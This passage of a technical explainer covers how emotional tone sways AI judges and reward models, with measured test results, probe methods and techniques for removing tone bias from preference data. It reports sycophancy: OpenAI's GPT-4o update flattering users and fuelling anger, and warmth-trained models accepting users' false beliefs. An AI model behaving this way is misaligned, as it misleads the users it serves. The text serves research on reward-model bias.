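Changing the tone reversed between 20% and 35% of verdicts, while a plain repeat reversed at most 3% and padding an answer with redundant words reversed at most 12%. Tone affected the oldest judge, ChatGPT, the least.

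The judges mostly marked emotional answers down. Their accuracy (how often they chose the answer written to be better) usually fell when the better answer was emotional and tended to rise when the worse one was. Cheerfulness had the smallest effect and fear the largest. The judges could probably detect the tone, since GPT-4-Turbo identified 96% of the sentiment cases when asked to look for possible biases in the judging prompts.

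### The same test in October 2026

The judges in that table are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's tests on two judges from 2024, five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer, such as "A is better" and "B is better", without writing text. The median typed model in the study costs about a thirty-seventh as much per verdict as a 2026 language model, which gives developers a reason to use them for labelling.

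The researchers ran the tone test on the 150 questions that have rewrites in CALM's public files. Each of the two answers appears in four tones, which gives about 1,200 altered pairs. They also shuffled the order of the answers, because CALM's files always put the better one first.

The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer. The last column shows how many verdicts per 100 reversed when the tone changed, minus how many changed when the researchers sent the same prompt twice.

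| Judge | Original answers | Emotional tone in the better answer | Emotional tone in the worse answer | Extra reversals per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% | 35 |
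| Typed decision models (median) | 99% | 42% | 100% | 29 |

When the better answer had an emotional tone, every 2026 judge preferred the worse answer more than half the time. Newer judges are much less sensitive to the order of the two answers, which changed 21 extra verdicts per 100 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for any 2026 language model, but they show no similar improvement on tone.

The results also agree with CALM's where the two studies overlap. GPT-4o kept 69% of its verdicts, compared with 69.9% in 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 81%, compared with 80.4% for the judge that CALM calls ChatGPT.

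These pooled rates make the effect look smaller than it is, because an emotional tone in the worse answer almost never changed a verdict. If that was also true of CALM's judges, a robustness rate of 65% means they kept nearly all their verdicts when the worse answer was emotional but only about 30% when the better answer was.

The effect depends strongly on the emotion. These are the median shares of verdicts that stayed the same when the better answer changed its tone:

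| Tone of the better answer | Typed decision models | 2026 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 67% | 56% |
| Angry | 38% | 20% |
| Sad | 31% | 25% |
| Fearful | 27% | 24% |

A judge's confidence is a poor indicator of whether tone decided its verdict. Most of the other biases seldom reversed verdicts to which a typed decision model had given a probability above 90%, but emotional tone reversed many of them. A developer who sent only the uncertain pairs to a human annotator would therefore miss many of the pairs that tone had decided.

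Tone can also shift a model's probability without reversing its verdict. On roughly a fifth of the altered pairs, the median typed decision model kept its verdict, but its probability moved by more than ten percentage points. This shift doesn't change a label that records only the winner, but it would affect training if a developer used the probability as a reward.

### Whether marking down emotion is a bias

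Both answers in these pairs are supposed to be correct, so an accuracy of 18% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.1 Sol had started choosing wrong answers. CALM instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write a worse answer that was just as factual and complete but less clear and coherent. In one pair, the better answer calmly works out that a pen costs $1, and the worse one concludes that "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude".

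The judges were therefore comparing two correct answers on presentation alone, which an emotional rewrite changes. Someone who asks for the price of two cars is better served by a plain calculation than by one that insults her or sounds afraid. The judging prompt told the judges to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names, but it didn't tell them to ignore tone, so a judge that marked down the angry answer was arguably following its instructions.

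Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. They found that the prompt accounted for about 90% of the variation in whether the language models reversed a verdict. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. This could mean some rewrites were simply bad. Human ratings of the same pairs would help determine whether they were, but neither study collected them.

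The cheerful rewrites are the most relevant to the worry about friendly wording. A cheerful tone reversed only about 2% of verdicts when added to the worse answer, but 44% of the 2026 language models' verdicts when added to the better one. On schoolwork, these judges therefore seem to penalise cheerfulness rather than give it undeserved credit. Voters on Chatbot Arena favoured cheerfulness, but they asked about all sorts of things, so the two results needn't conflict.

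Replacing human annotators with an AI judge could therefore reverse the tone effect instead of removing it. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback show no sign of a strong overall penalty for positive tone, since the more positive reply wins slightly more than half the time. However, length may explain that slight advantage, and there could still be a penalty on maths questions.

It isn't known whether the AI judges' bias against emotional answers comes from preference labels, because their developers haven't published the training data. Lukassen and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with two typed decision models that are versions of it, Perplexity Decider and Clef. Tone reversed 29 extra verdicts per 100 for each decision model and 35 for Qwen, so the training that turned Qwen into a decision model doesn't seem to have created the effect.

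### Reading preferences from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for preferences inside a language model. As the model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of activations for a reply and *w* the list of weights, a preference probe predicts

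P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(x_A − x_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with *w·x* as the reply's score. Training a reward model adjusts a whole network to produce the score, while training a probe adjusts only the weights *w*, which are applied to an existing network's activations *x*.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained probes of this kind on UltraFeedback. They took the activations at the last token of the chosen reply and subtracted those of the rejected reply, in three small language models before and after training each with six methods that learn from preferences. Two methods, KTO and GRPO, made chosen and rejected replies easier to separate. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three model families.

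Easier separation did not come with better answers from the models themselves, so these results don't support reading it as a better internal sense of quality. KTO gave the best separation, but in all three families the model trained with it scored slightly lower on MT-Bench than the original. DPO reduced the separation in the Llama and Qwen models, and both scored slightly higher. These differences are small, and an AI judge graded only 80 turns per model.

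A preference probe can predict the labels without using quality at all, because sentiment is also linearly readable from the activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a single direction in the activations that captures much of a text's sentiment. If *u* is that direction, then *u·x* is roughly a reply's sentiment, and *u·(x_A − x_B)* is the sentiment gap between two replies. Setting the probe's weights *w* equal to *u* gives a sentiment-only baseline. Fitting selects weights that predict the labels, so if sentiment predicts them, the probe will probably use it, along with length and anything else that helps.

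Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used a different kind of probe. They showed a language model both replies in one prompt, ending it once with a statement that Choice 1 was better and once with a statement that Choice 2 was. The probe takes as input the difference between the activations at "1" and at "2", so it uses the model's comparison of the replies instead of the replies themselves. On MT-Bench its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.8 out of 1. It agreed with the human majority better than the same model's written verdicts did. But the probe can inherit a tone bias from the model's comparison or from the human labels used to train it.

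### Three checks on a preference probe

A researcher should first run a sentiment-only baseline on the same held-out pairs. The VADER baseline barely beats chance on UltraFeedback, so a probe that was right 70% of the time there would clearly be using information that VADER doesn't capture. That information could still be sentiment, because the model's activations reflect context that a word list misses. A fairer baseline would predict the label from *u·(x_A − x_B)* alone. A probe that beat this baseline could still be using sentiment; Kirin makes the same point about length.

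The researcher can then test the probe on discordant pairs, allowing for the drop in accuracy that mislabelled pairs produce by themselves.

The most direct check is to remove the sentiment direction and train the probe again. If *u* has length 1, the calculation is

x′ = x − (u·x)u

The new activations *x′* have no component along *u*, so two replies whose activations differed only in that direction now have identical ones. Retraining the probe matters because its old weights were fitted with sentiment available. If the old probe used sentiment but other features predict the labels nearly as well, the retrained probe may do almost as well without it.

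The result depends on how the researcher found *u*. A direction learned from film reviews separates praise from criticism, and removing it might also remove part of the model's judgement of the reply. Learning *u* from warm and flat rewrites with the same content would be better. Removing one direction may also leave some sentiment information behind. When Tigges and colleagues removed theirs, a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews lost 76% of its accuracy above chance, so some usable information remained. After removing *u*, the researcher should try to predict sentiment from *x′*. If sentiment is still predictable, the retrained preference probe could be using it too.

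A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because when tone is a mediator, removing the sentiment direction also removes some of the evidence of quality.

Neither group describes any of these three checks when explaining how it built and tested its probes. Sinha and colleagues evaluate theirs with standard measures of classification accuracy, and Maiya and colleagues compare theirs with verdicts obtained by prompting and with fine-tuned models.

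Maiya and colleagues do report one test that resembles the check on discordant pairs. They used LLMBar, a set of pairs in which only one reply follows the user's instruction. In its adversarial part, the bad replies have superficially appealing qualities, which can include a more engaging tone. Llama 3.1 70B did worse on these pairs with both probes and written verdicts, but the probes held up better, which is mildly encouraging. However, LLMBar's pairs aren't sorted by sentiment, and tone is only one of the appealing qualities, so we can't tell from this result how much of the remaining error is due to tone.

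### Training a chatbot to sound warm

If a reward model scores warm answers too highly, a chatbot trained on those scores will probably become warmer. The added warmth might be harmless, or even welcome, if the content of the answers stays the same.

In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models on replies rewritten with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They report error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models, on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained the same way to sound cold showed no comparable loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the higher error rates.

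The experiment suggests that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, even when the facts in the training examples are unchanged. It doesn't show that annotators reward warmth or that a reward model would pass on such a preference, because the models imitated warm replies directly and the experiment used no preference labels.

It also only partly separates tone from agreement. The warm models made more errors even on questions where the user had stated no belief, and agreement with the user can't explain those errors. But the rewritten replies included validating language, which is close to agreement, and the models may have generalised from validating feelings to validating claims.

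### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming sycophantic is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced this partly to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believed the update as a whole had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

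The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about tone in preference labels than its fame suggests. A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of the new signal alone. Most of the behaviour it describes is also a matter of content. A reply that encourages someone to act on an angry impulse is bad advice in any tone, and fuelling anger would probably lower a reply's sentiment score.

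The OpenAI case shows that user feedback can reward qualities a developer doesn't want, and that approval from the same users won't reveal the problem. OpenAI's checks before the release included no specific test for sycophancy, so its account has no before-and-after measurements that could separate how much of the thumbs-up data reflected friendly wording from how much reflected agreement.

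## Collecting and training on comparisons so that tone counts only where intended

A developer can deal with tone when collecting labels or when training a reward model on them. Collection matters more, because a single label doesn't show which difference between the replies decided it, and training can't recover judgements the annotators didn't make.

### Separate ratings

The most direct remedy is to ask about tone separately. Before choosing between the replies, an annotator would rate each one's correctness with sources at hand, then its helpfulness, then how well its tone suits the user. Having different people rate the tone would reduce the halo effect.

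NVIDIA uses most of this procedure for its HelpSteer datasets, but without a tone rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators rated each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better reply, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. The guidelines gave them a list of priorities that put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and left out tone. Annotators who thought two replies were otherwise tied had to prefer the shorter one, so a sentence of sympathy could make a reply lose the comparison.

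Training on ratings doesn't seem to make a reward model worse. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on the RewardBench test, while the best model trained from scratch on the choices scored 92.7%. But the ratings are coarser than the choices, because annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. Extra ratings also take time, and a developer still has to decide how much the tone rating should count.

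### What written reasons reveal

The reasons annotators gave for their preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference seldom mention tone. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had a language model check 6,618 of these reasons. It found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% discussed correctness, but only 5.9% discussed any stylistic factor, such as friendliness or humour. Friendliness came up in 1.4%, politeness in 0.6% and empathy in 0.5%. They take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance.

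The guidance may have worked, but it may also have taught annotators which reasons to give. Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, an annotator could be sincerely mistaken about her reasons. She could prefer a reply because it was friendly but believe she chose it because it was "well written", which came up in 38% of the reasons given. There was no comparison group without the guidance.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. They counted keywords in the annotators' reasons and found words related to correctness in 49.4%, coherence in 49.5% and verbosity in 31.2%. Their keyword lists contain no words for tone, so these figures can't show that tone had little influence.

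The counts are also unreliable. The later paper gives 67.7% for correctness words in the older dataset, but the older paper gives 12.9% using the same word list. Either the method changed or one figure is wrong. The higher figure seems more plausible, since the language model found correctness in 61.4%. The average reason also shrank from 483 characters to 215, which leaves less room for any topic.

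A more important limitation is that the newer dataset leaves out some of the conversations in which tone matters most. Annotators had to skip unsafe requests, as well as requests for medical, legal or financial advice, for which the guidelines give the example of a question from someone feeling depressed or suicidal. We could learn little about these conversations from even a perfect record of annotators' reasons on the remaining prompts.

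Written reasons are more useful for checking labels than for training. A reward model trained to write a reason before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

### Choosing between replies or scoring each one

Seeing two replies side by side may make differences in tone more noticeable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open language models as judges. Each judge either chose between two replies or scored each reply separately from 1 to 7.

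On MT-Bench, the researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then told another model to make the losing reply more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic while keeping its facts and mistakes. They counted how often the judge switched to the rewritten reply.

| Change to the losing reply | Verdict flipped, choosing between replies | Verdict flipped, scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
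| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to tone. Despite its name, the sycophantic rewrite used instructions that mostly called for politeness, consideration and encouragement, so it probably made many replies warmer without adding flattery.

A second test used pairs of replies verified to be equal in quality, since both followed every formatting instruction and the judge had to consider nothing else. Judges who scored the replies separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges who chose between them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Separate scoring still detected real failures to follow instructions, even when the failing reply sounded assertive, which suggests that insensitivity alone does not explain the identical scores.

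This is good evidence for scoring replies separately when the judge is a language model and the criterion is clear, but it doesn't cover human annotators. It also doesn't show that judges generally prefer warmth, because Tripathi and colleagues changed only losing replies on MT-Bench and so couldn't have seen a polite rewrite make a winning reply lose. In the CALM tests, emotional rewrites did make winning replies lose.

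### Matching tone before labelling

Another option is to have annotators compare replies with the same tone, so they can't choose one for being warmer. Researchers can select pairs with similar tone ratings or rewrite one reply to match the other, though rewriting risks changing the content.

Matching responses on tone keeps tone from affecting the labels, but it doesn't teach a reward model to ignore tone. The tone term added to the Bradley-Terry formula, γ(t_A − t_B), is zero whenever the tones match, so the labels contain no information about γ. A reward model trained only on such pairs may keep any bias toward warm words that it inherited from its underlying language model.

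Developers can solve this by collecting the label on the tone-matched versions and then training on the originals. Suppose a cold correct reply and a warm incorrect one are both rewritten in a neutral tone before labelling, and the annotator chooses the correct one. The developer attaches that label to the original pair and trains the reward model on an example in which the colder reply wins. This only makes sense if tone shouldn't affect the verdict. For a condolence message, matching would remove part of what the annotator is supposed to judge.

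### Repeated judgements

Asking annotators to judge some items twice can show whose labels are unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues ran this kind of check on existing datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

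Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers studied label validity in general and didn't test tone. They also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

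Someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering on consistency may favour strict annotators partly because of how the scale works. Filtering this way could change whose standards the labels express as well as how reliable they are.

Consistency checks also can't detect a stable preference for warmth. An annotator who always picks the friendlier reply will agree with herself every time. One who judges content but makes random mistakes in 20% of pairs will agree with herself in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats, so a filter based on self-agreement would remove her and keep the biased annotator. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

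A better repeat for detecting the influence of tone would show the annotator the same pair some weeks later with the tones swapped. If she switches replies to stay with the warm wording, she chose on tone. Such repeats take up some of the labelling budget, but a few dozen per person would identify the annotators most influenced by tone.

### Balancing concordant and discordant pairs

A developer who already has labels can change how much each pair counts in training. The usual loss for a reward model, summed over all pairs, is

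L = −Σ wᵢ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where *r* is the score, σ is the logistic function and every weight *wᵢ* is 1. If a share *c* of the pairs is concordant, a weight of 0.5/c for each concordant pair and 0.5/(1 − c) for each discordant pair gives both groups the same total influence. The rule "pick the more positive reply" is then right exactly half the time, by weight.

The cost is that wrong labels are more common in discordant pairs, so balancing gives them more influence too. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the effect depends on how often the better reply really is the warmer one:

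| Better reply is warmer | Concordant pairs | Weight of a discordant pair relative to a concordant one | Wrong labels, by weight, after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 1.3 | 21% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.9 | 25% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.8 | 36% |

The extra noise is negligible when the imbalance is mild. In the last row, however, more than two thirds of the discordant labels are wrong, so balancing mostly amplifies mistakes. Balancing is therefore least safe when tone and preference are most strongly linked.

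Recording how strongly annotators preferred a reply may help. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, clear or strong preference, which raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. They argue that mistakes are more common among slight preferences. Multiplying this weight by the balancing weight would reduce the influence of discordant pairs with only a slight preference, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

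Balancing a whole dataset at once may also have little effect. With VADER's scores, 52% of the HH-RLHF pairs are concordant, so the weights would be 0.96 for concordant pairs and 1.04 for discordant ones. If warm replies tend to win on harmless requests and lose on dangerous ones, the developer would have to balance each type separately. But on dangerous requests, the discordant pairs include many sensible refusals, and balancing would shift weight from those pairs to ones in which a cheerful, possibly harmful reply won.

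### Adding rewritten pairs

A developer can also use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds new pairs instead of reweighting existing ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies it to four reward models that relied too heavily on length, lists, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

The researchers first measured the problem with pairs of rewrites that differed mainly in one feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of these pairs, which the researchers call miscalibration. The models' rate of choosing the exaggerated version also differed from people's rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

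They then looked for training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the *rejected* reply, and kept the label. After further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, average miscalibration fell to 32.5% and the gap to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same.

The results varied widely by feature. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, the closest of the five features to a friendly tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did, so they had no excess preference for sycophancy for the extra training to correct.

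Adding a feature only to rejected replies teaches a model to penalise that feature rather than ignore it. Suppose the chosen reply has a content advantage *k* of 1, and the reward model gives warmth a weight *w*. If warmth appears only in the rejected reply, the loss is −ln σ(k − w). If the developer adds a second pair in which only the chosen reply is warm, the total loss is −ln σ(k − w) − ln σ(k + w).

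| Weight on warmth, w | Loss, warmth only in rejected reply | Loss, warmth in either reply |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

In the middle column, the loss keeps falling as the weight on warmth becomes more negative, so training will push the model towards scoring warm replies lower. In the last column, the loss is lowest when that weight is zero. To keep tone from affecting a reward model's scores, the developer should make a warm and a flat version of each reply, then train on both pairs that match a warm version of one reply with a flat version of the other, using the same label for both pairs.

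*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find biases without listing them in advance. A model proposes mechanisms that could explain a reward model's choices, and the researchers keep those that seem unrelated to quality. They then add these features to rejected replies and train on the results. The mechanisms could include a preference for warm wording, but someone would still have to decide whether that preference was unrelated to quality. Because the features are added only to rejected replies, this method could also overcorrect.

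A drawback of two-sided augmentation is that a reward model trained to ignore tone gives the same score to a flat reply and a sympathetic one, even when a user has just lost her mother. A chatbot trained on those scores isn't rewarded for sympathy, and may become less sympathetic if anything else in training favours shorter replies.

### Penalising the link between reward and sentiment

A developer could also leave the pairs alone and add a penalty to the loss:

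L_total = L + λρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the reward gap and the sentiment gap across a batch of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes training toward scores that predict the labels without rising or falling with sentiment.

Penalizing the covariance between reward and warmth goes wrong when better replies really are warmer. Suppose quality and warmth each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. If the reward is quality plus *w* times warmth, its covariance with warmth is 0.3 + *w*, which is zero only when *w* is −0.3. The penalty therefore makes the reward model lower a reply's score for being warm. Of two equally good replies, the one that is one standard deviation warmer would win only 43% of the time.

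The developer can avoid this by penalising the squared difference between the scores of warm and flat rewrites of the same reply, because the two rewrites are equal in quality. This requires good rewrites, however, and once the developer has them, augmentation may be just as easy.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a related method. It trains a reward model so that its internal representation of a pair of replies carries less information about a chosen attribute, such as which reply is longer. The researchers tested the method on length, sycophancy and format. Even with this method, the correlation between length and reward was 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer replies can be better.

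Other approaches are designed to separate wanted from unwanted influences without a penalty of this kind. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat each text as the product of hidden factors, only some of them relevant to preferences, and estimate these factors before training the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects biases in an existing reward model as it scores replies, including biases related to length and the number of words a reply shares with the prompt. Warmth would be a harder test for either method than length or shared words, because it is more often part of a good reply.

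### Preserving the mix of preferences during training

Small biases can grow when a chatbot learns in rounds. In online preference learning, the chatbot writes new replies, a reward model or the chatbot itself picks the better ones, and those choices become training data for the next round. If the model picking replies slightly favours cheerful ones, each round can start from a more cheerful chatbot than the last.

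Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried to preserve the original mix of preferences. They took 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o guess which features explained each choice. The features covered style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness, with five possible features in each area. They then trained a classifier to predict suitable features from the prompt alone.

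For each round of training, they adjusted the classifier's predictions so that the average over all *N* new prompts matched the original mix *P*:

(1/N) Σ q(x) = P

Here *q(x)* is the list of probabilities for the five features in one area, given prompt *x*. For instance, if a gentle tone explained 20% of the original choices, it would be selected for about 20% of the new prompts. GPT-4o turned the selected features into instructions, which the chatbot followed when writing its replies.

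After four rounds with a small open model, the method had a win rate of 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 13.1% for standard online training with an external reward model. In this test, GPT-4 compares replies, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The method's replies were also shorter, at about 1,190 characters compared with 1,710.

Much of the improvement depended on how the chatbot generated its pairs, although the researchers attribute it to preserving the mix. In their tests with parts of the method removed, preserving the mix but using one set of instructions for both replies gave a win rate of only 10.8%, below the standard method. Using two different sets raised it to 12.3%, and making them gradually more similar over the rounds raised it to 15.2%. The results also combine all five areas, so they don't show what preserving tone alone achieved.

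Kim and colleagues' method needs a strong language model to extract features and write instructions. More importantly, it preserves whatever mix it starts with. If the original judges chose cheerful replies too often, the method would keep that preference from growing but wouldn't remove it.

### A worked choice for two chatbots

Suppose one developer is building a model to answer factual questions and another is building a support chatbot for a phone company. Both have separate ratings for correctness (*C*) and for how well the tone suits the user (*T*), each from 0 to 1, and combine them as

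reward = C + γT

The table shows four invented replies to the bereaved user who wants to cancel her mother's contract.

| Reply | C | T | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps, flat | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Right steps, sober sympathy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 2.08 |
| Right steps, exclamation marks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| A wrong step, sober sympathy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.58 |

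For the factual model, γ should be zero. Its developer can verify answers against references, collect labels on pairs matched in tone, and train on warm and flat versions of both replies. The main test would be whether the reward model scores a cold right answer above a warm wrong one. Because this reward won't shape the model's manner, the developer should set a plain, courteous style through instructions.

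For the support chatbot, a γ of 0.3 ranks the sympathetic correct reply first and the one with exclamation marks last among the correct replies, because *T* measures suitability, not cheerfulness. With a γ of 1.2, the sympathetic reply with a wrong step ranks above the flat correct one. The two tie when 1 + 0.3γ = 0.5 + 0.9γ, at γ ≈ 0.83.

Even a tone weight of 0.3 would be too high for smaller mistakes. If the wrong step lowered *C* only to 0.9, the sympathetic reply would score 1.17 and beat the flat correct reply's 1.09. Comparing tone only among replies that pass a correctness check would be safer, but it requires more verification and makes the result depend on where the developer sets the pass mark.

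The support developer should collect tone ratings mainly on conversations where users are upset, and use tone-neutral augmentation for routine questions such as how to find a bill. She should also test the finished chatbot's accuracy on both kinds of prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's models made more errors after training on warm replies with unchanged facts, so the chatbot could still get the cancellation steps wrong even if the reward ranks these four replies correctly.
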